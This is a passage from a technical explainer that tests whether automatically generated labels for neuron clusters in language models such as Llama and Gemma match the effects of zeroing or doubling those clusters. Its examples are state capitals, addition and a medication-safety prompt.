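These estimates use the same two terms as the earlier formula for removing a neuron, except that y′ and y″ now measure how the outcome responds to the multiplier. A label that names an effect implies a sign for y′. The y′ term changes the outcome in opposite directions in the two runs, while the y″ term changes it in the same direction in both. General damage tends to resemble the effect of the y″ term, because a model can behave worse whether its neurons are too weak or too strong.

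Suppose a cluster's label is about caution. If zeroing its neurons' activations raises the rate of unsafe answers from 28% to 40%, and doubling them does the same, there is no sign that the cluster promotes caution. The zeroing result alone would have seemed to confirm the label. Subtracting one result from the other cancels the part they share. The formulas are only approximate for changes this large, so the difference is a rough guide.

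### Labels that held for state capitals

Arora and colleagues asked Llama for the capital of the state containing Dallas, then set 25 of ADAG's clusters to zero, one at a time. Four of them had noticeable effects:

| Cluster set to zero | Most likely answers |
|---|---|
| None | Austin 96.5% |
| capital city first token | Texas 93.4%, Oklahoma 3.2% |
| Dallas Texas | Austin 52.7%, Oklahoma 22.1%, Atlanta 11.8% |
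| capital city initiation | Austin 87.9%, Texas 9.3% |
| not[southern capitals] | Austin 98.4%, Texas 1.2% |

Steering each of the other 21 clusters left "Austin" between 94% and 97%. These results are a rough control, showing that Llama can still answer correctly without a typical cluster from this graph.

The two largest effects fit their labels. Without the "capital city first token" cluster, Llama names the state instead of its capital. Without the "Dallas Texas" cluster, it identifies the state in question less reliably, but it still tends to name capitals, such as Atlanta. The answer "Oklahoma" is probably the start of "Oklahoma City".

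Removing the "not[southern capitals]" cluster more than doubles the odds of "Austin", p / (1 − p), from about 28 to 1 to about 62 to 1, as the cluster's label implies. The change in probability looks tiny because "Austin" was already close to 100%.

The researchers repeated the test on questions whose answers are Sacramento and Atlanta. Zeroing the cluster labeled "capital city first token" made Llama answer "California" and "Georgia", so the label matched the effect in all three tests. Llama normally gets the Atlanta question wrong. Judging by the results of zeroing clusters that make almost no difference, it gives "Georgia" a probability of about 63% and "Atlanta" about 34%. When the researchers zeroed a cluster labeled "state name bias", "Atlanta" rose to 43.6% and "Georgia" fell to 34.0%. Both changes fit the label, and this result is hard to explain as damage because Llama's answer improved.

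Other labels matched the effects of steering less well on the same question. Removing the cluster labeled "not[southern capitals]" should have made "Atlanta" more likely, but the probability of "Atlanta" fell to 26.6%. Removing the cluster labeled "Georgia Savannah" cut "Atlanta" to 5.5% and raised "Georgia" to 75.8%. The rise in "Georgia" seems to contradict the label, but probabilities must add up to 100%, so "Georgia" may have gained simply because "Atlanta" lost. Publishing the change in each answer's logit would show whether this was the reason.

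A label can also be too narrow. In Qwen3 32B, a larger model, zeroing a cluster labeled "Sacramento S-capitals" reduced the probability of "Austin" from nearly 100% to 1.0%. A reader would not expect this from the label. In their text, Arora and colleagues describe the cluster more broadly, as one for capitals, which fits the result much better.

ADAG's tests on capitals only used zeroing. Patel and colleagues steered in both directions on their 100 questions about capitals, half with a US state as the middle step and half with a country. Their method found a group for the middle step on 97 of the questions. Suppressing that group lowered the probability of the correct answer, and doubling its activations raised that probability, including on questions that Gemma-2-2B had initially got wrong.

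This is good evidence that the groups matter and that their effects have the expected sign. It is weaker evidence that the names are exact, because Patel and colleagues don't report the same test on other groups from the same graphs. If doubling a group for southern states helped "Austin" as much as doubling "Texas" did, the test couldn't distinguish between the two names. The researchers also knew which state or country to look for. Someone investigating an unfamiliar behaviour would have to choose among all the groups without that help.

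### Swapping one state for another

A more demanding test is to predict which new answer will appear. Birardi and Paulo (2025) ran this test on Gemma-2-2B in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, using groups named by a fixed set of rules.

For each question, a language model writes four or five short probe prompts about the concepts involved, such as "The capital city of Texas is Austin". A program then records where each feature fires on these probes. If a feature fires most strongly on "Texas" in at least 80% of the probes, the program names it "Texas". If a feature fires on small words such as "is" just before an important word, the program names it after the important word. For example, it names one feature "Say (capital)" because, on the probes, the feature also fires on "the" and "as" shortly before "capital". In the Dallas question alone, that feature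 fires on "is" and looks like a detector for "is". Features with the same name and role form a group.

A program writes these names, so a summarizer can't embellish them. But the language model still influences them by choosing which concepts the probes cover.

To test the names, Birardi and Paulo suppress the groups for one entity and amplify those for another. For example, Gemma normally answers "Indianapolis" when asked for the capital of the state containing Fort Wayne. They suppress the groups for Indiana and its capital, and amplify those for Minnesota and its capital. If the names are right, Gemma should now answer "Saint Paul". Random damage could easily stop Gemma from answering "Indianapolis", but would rarely make it answer "Saint Paul".

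The paper counts 44,596 interventions, while Birardi and Paulo's conference abstract, *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting*, gives 45,596. The success rates for the four subjects are:

| Subject | Pairs | Labeled groups, best setting | Labeled groups, default setting | Random features | Most influential features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US state capitals | 2,450 | 72.8% | 31.4% | 0.7% | 4.2% |
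| Authors of books | 90 | 77.8% | 6.7% | 0.0% | 4.4% |
| Founders of companies | 132 | 41.7% | 23.5% | 7.6% | 1.1% |
| First names of painters | 90 | 18.9% | 4.4% | 1.1% | 7.1% |

The "best setting" column is generous because it counts a pair as a success if any attempt worked. For each pair, the researchers tried seven combinations of groups (the city, the state, the capital and every mixture of these) and searched for a better strength if the default failed. They ran the same search over strengths for the random features but made only three attempts. The default column uses all the groups at one fixed strength, so it is closer to what a user would get on a first try.

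The paper's figures for random features on capitals are also inconsistent. An appendix gives a success rate of 4.6% for single random sets and 0.7% for the best of three, but the best of three can't succeed less often than the average set. Neither figure undermines the main result, because even seven independent attempts at 4.6% each would succeed only 28% of the time, far below 72.8%. The evidence for painters is weak under any setting.

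A smaller experiment tested the labels more directly. The researchers tried to change the answers for the other 49 states to "Austin". They succeeded for 40 states with their own groups and for 38 with groups that a person had made. When they shuffled the person's labels among the same features, they succeeded for none. The features hadn't changed, so the labels must have contained useful information about which features to amplify.

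The 100 most influential features, without labels, worked for only six states. In an earlier version of this control, they had worked for 69% of states because the software accidentally passed along the labels from the researchers' own method.

Birardi and Paulo also measured how often the original answer disappeared. On state capitals, this happened in 93% of runs with labeled groups and 83% with random features. For the other three subjects, random features removed the original answer more often than the labeled groups did. These interventions amplified some features up to 20 times, so they were much harsher than zeroing a cluster. Still, because random features can also remove the original answer, its loss is weak evidence for a label. In ADAG's Dallas example, the appearance of other capitals is more informative than the fall in "Austin".

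Some failures show what is wrong with a label. When the researchers tried to replace Vermont with Kansas, Gemma named Hutchinson, a city in Kansas, instead of the capital, Topeka. The features in the "Kansas" group seem to represent the state's cities in general. Similarly, features supposed to represent the company Oculus made Gemma answer "Rift", the name of the company's product. A test that only checked whether the original answer became less likely would have counted both labels as correct.

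### Twenty clusters for a medication prompt

All of these questions have a known answer and middle step. ADAG's other main experiment is closer to what a safety researcher would want from cluster labels. It uses a prompt that sometimes leads Llama to give unsafe advice about medication.

Transluce had previously found the prompt and varied its wording in about 150 ways. Arora and colleagues traced Llama's response to every version and sorted the neurons into 20 clusters. They then used the original prompt, multiplied each cluster's activations by 0 or 2 at every token, and sampled 50 responses per setting. They used another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to classify each response as safe or unsafe.

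Without steering, 28% of the responses were judged unsafe. Transluce reported 5.5% for the same prompt with a different judge, so the absolute rate means little. Comparisons between settings are more useful because the same judge rated the responses in every setting.

Ten of the 20 labels suggest caution, refusal or redirection. If such a label describes what the cluster does to the response, zeroing the cluster should raise the unsafe rate and doubling it should lower the rate. Arora and colleagues didn't sort the labels this way. The table below is an interpretation of their published results, and choosing the ten labels took some judgment ("empathetic redirection" is the most debatable). The margins for the two rates are theirs and are roughly one standard error. The margins in the last column assume 50 independent responses per setting.

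| Label | Unsafe when zeroed | Unsafe when doubled | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| pills safety redirect | 88 ± 5% | 20 ± 5% | +68 ± 7 |
| cautious medication hedging | 54 ± 6% | 26 ± 5% | +28 ± 9 |
| medical safety disclaimers | 44 ± 6% | 36 ± 5% | +8 ± 10 |
| advice safety refusal | 46 ± 5% | 42 ± 6% | +4 ± 10 |
| cautious medical hedging | 48 ± 6% | 46 ± 6% | +2 ± 10 |
| empathetic redirection | 38 ± 6% | 42 ± 6% | −4 ± 10 |
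| system-safety disclaimers | 34 ± 6% | 40 ± 6% | −6 ± 10 |
| medical advice refusal | 30 ± 6% | 46 ± 6% | −16 ± 10 |
| safety refusal trigger | 28 ± 5% | 66 ± 6% | −38 ± 9 |
| medication safety deflection | 0 ± 0% | 38 ± 6% | −38 ± 7 |

The difference should be positive for all ten labels, but it is positive for five and negative for five. It is clearly positive for two labels and clearly negative for two. For the other six, it is too small to determine its sign with only 50 responses per setting.

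Of the ten labels, "Pills safety redirect" best matches the effects of steering. Zeroing the cluster's 13 neurons raised the unsafe rate from 28% to 88%, a change far too large to be chance. Doubling them lowered the rate to 20%, but that drop could easily be chance.

The "Medication safety deflection" cluster does the opposite of what its label suggests. With its neurons set to zero, none of the 50 responses was unsafe, though the true rate could plausibly be as high as 6% despite the reported ± 0. A developer who trusted the label might amplify this cluster to make Llama safer, but doing so would probably make it no safer or even less safe.

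The wording of a label doesn't help a user tell whether it is good. "Cautious medication hedging" and "cautious medical hedging" sound interchangeable, but steering has a clear effect in the expected direction only for the first.

Correlations don't identify the good labels either. The researchers correlated each cluster's attribution on versions of the prompt with how often those versions drew unsafe advice. "Medication safety deflection" contributed more on versions that drew safer answers (r = −0.57), which fits its label but not the steering result. The sign of the correlation agrees with the direction of the steering effect for 11 of the 20 clusters, about as many as expected by chance. Those 11 include the two clusters the main text discusses most, "pills safety redirect" and "ridiculous-to-introductory".

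### Signs of a general disturbance

Doubling raised the unsafe rate for 17 of the 20 clusters, whatever their labels. The median rate was 42% after doubling and 28% without steering. Ten clusters raised the rate both when zeroed and when doubled, and none lowered it both times. This is the pattern to expect if steering almost any cluster disturbs Llama enough to weaken its usual caution.

Doubling also made the responses less coherent for every cluster, and the average share of incoherent responses rose from 5% to about 13%. These figures are a little uncertain because some, including the 5%, can't be exact shares of 50 responses, and the paper doesn't explain why.

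Part of the pattern could arise because the measured baseline was too low by chance. If increases and decreases were equally likely, 17 or more increases out of 20 would happen about once in 800 tries. But that calculation assumes the comparisons are independent, and all 20 use the same 50 unsteered responses. If the true unsteered rate is 35%, the measured change for every cluster is 7 points too high. The average rate after doubling is 43%, which is about 2.3 standard errors above the baseline when this shared uncertainty is included. Chance therefore seems unlikely to explain the whole increase. Sampling 1,000 unsteered responses would cut the baseline's standard error from 6 points to 1.4.

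Arora and colleagues report no control with random neurons for this prompt. Doubling random sets of neurons, matched as described for the 9.8 example, would show how much of the increase comes from disturbance alone. If such sets typically raised the unsafe rate to 42%, then 20% for "pills safety redirect" would look like a real protective effect, and 38% for "medication safety deflection" would be close to the rate for random sets. If random sets left the rate at 28%, the increases would be due more to these particular clusters.

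The missing control weakens some conclusions more than others. A general disturbance that makes Llama less cautious can't explain why zeroing "medication safety deflection" removed all the unsafe responses. It also can't easily explain why zeroing "ridiculous-to-introductory" lowered the rate of unsafe responses to 12% while doubling it raised the rate to 90%.

### What the labels were meant to describe

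A good objection to this reading of the table is that ADAG doesn't try to describe whole responses. Arora and colleagues traced attribution from the last token before Llama begins to answer, so ADAG's descriptions concern only the prompt and the first token of the answer.

A cluster might, for example, promote "I" as the first word, which can begin either "I can't recommend taking any of them" or "I would take the first one". A label such as "safety refusal trigger" could then reflect a real link with the openings of refusals and still be a poor guide to the rest of the response. Steering also continues while Llama writes later tokens, when the same neurons may do something else.

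This defense works better for the descriptions than for the labels. The longer descriptions can state that an effect applies to the next token, but a label of one to three words leaves that out. Most users who see the label "medication safety deflection" will think of a response that avoids giving unsafe advice.

A builder can also test the narrower meaning by listing the first tokens that the cluster should promote, then measuring their probabilities with the cluster zeroed and with it doubled. Arora and colleagues published such probabilities for capitals and addition, but not for the medication prompt. If the probabilities changed as expected, "safety refusal trigger" would accurately describe the opening of the response but be misleading about its safety. If they didn't, the label would be wrong even in the narrower sense.

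Labels that describe triggers can also make the most important clusters easy to overlook. "Ridiculous-to-introductory" refers to a word in the prompt and to the kind of text that follows. Nothing in the label relates to safety, but doubling this cluster had the largest effect of any doubling in the experiment. "Unsafe pill advice framing" sounds like the obvious cause of unsafe responses, but zeroing that cluster raised the unsafe rate to 56%. Someone who chose which clusters to investigate by their labels would probably have started with the wrong one.

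### An addition problem where the answer never changed

Arora and colleagues also steered the clusters that ADAG found for addition. For 18 + 24, they zeroed and doubled 57 of the 256 clusters, one at a time. The most likely answer was 42 every time.

This doesn't mean that the clusters had no effect. The tables omit the unsteered probabilities, but most clusters leave "42" at about 93% and "18", the first number in the question, at about 7%. Several move these figures a good deal:

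| Label | Zeroed | Doubled |
|---|---|---|
| correct large addition | 42: 70.3%, 18: 29.3% | 42: 98.8%, 18: 0.9% |
| first operand echo | 42: 75.4%, 18: 24.4% | 42: 99.6%, 18: 0.3% |
| correct even operand sums | 42: 81.2%, 18: 14.1% | 42: 93.0%, 18: 6.7% |
| sums near 42 | 42: 93.8%, 18: 5.3% | 42: 89.1%, 18: 10.6% |
| ones digit 5 bias | 42: 98.0%, 18: 2.0% | 42: 75.0%, 18: 24.4% |

The effects of both zeroing and doubling clearly contradict the label "first operand echo". The label implies that the cluster makes Llama repeat the first number, "18", so zeroing the cluster should make "18" less likely and doubling it should make "18" more likely. Instead, zeroing raised the probability of "18" from about 7% to 24%, and doubling reduced it to almost zero. The cluster seems to prevent the echo, in which case ADAG's summarizer should have written "not[first operand echo]".

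"Sums near 42" also moved slightly in the wrong direction in both tests, even though its label includes the right answer. Doubling "ones digit 5 bias" made "18" more likely, but no number ending in 5 appeared among the top five answers.

The cluster "correct even operand sums" has a small effect that fits its label well. When the researchers zeroed this cluster, the odd answers 41 and 43 rose from almost nothing to 2.8% and 1.5%. Zeroing a similarly named cluster, "correct even sums", mostly raised another even number, 40. Someone who looked only at the top answer would have missed this difference.

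Redundancy could explain why no single cluster changed the answer. If several clusters each push Llama towards 42, the others can keep that answer on top when one is missing. The gap between the logits of the two leading answers shows how this might work:

gap = ln(probability of 42 / probability of 18)

The normal gap is ln(93.0 / 6.7), or about 2.6. Zeroing "correct large addition" reduces it by 1.8, and zeroing "first operand echo" reduces it by 1.5. Neither reduction is large enough to change Llama's answer by itself. If the two effects add, zeroing both clusters would give a gap of about −0.6, and Llama would answer 18.

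Arora and colleagues didn't publish a test of steering pairs of clusters, so this is only a prediction. The effects may not add up, because other neurons can compensate or the two clusters may work through the same later neurons. Testing all 1,596 pairs of the 57 clusters would take little compute, since each pair needs only one next-token prediction.

Dividing the neurons into 256 clusters may also have separated some that work together. If ADAG spread neurons like the 28 addition neurons from the previous section over several clusters, testing one cluster at a time would make each look less important than the whole group is. A builder can check for this by repeating the experiment with 32 or 64 clusters, or by zeroing larger and larger combinations of clusters until the answer changes.

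### Scoring labels by their predictions

A builder can turn these comparisons into a score for the labels. Someone who hasn't seen the steering results uses each cluster's label to predict which outcome should change and in which direction. A language model could do this for many clusters. It should be able to answer "no prediction" for labels such as "ridiculous-to-introductory", and the builder should report how often it does.

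The builder then zeroes and doubles each cluster and counts how often the difference between the two results has the predicted sign. With 20 independent predictions, random guessing would get 15 or more right only about 2% of the time. Rescoring with the labels shuffled among the clusters gives a better baseline, because it accounts for outcomes that tend to move the same way whatever the label.

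The samples need to be larger than in the medication experiment. With 50 responses per setting, the difference between two rates has a standard error of up to 10 percentage points, which is why six of the ten cautious labels were unclear. With 400 responses per setting, it is at most 3.5 points. Testing 20 clusters in both directions would then take 16,000 short responses, which is practical for a model as small as Llama.

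An interface could show the steering results beside each label, such as "medication safety deflection: unsafe answers 28% normally, 0% when zeroed, 38% when doubled". The user would immediately see that the results contradict the label. If nobody has steered a cluster, it could show "effect not tested" instead.
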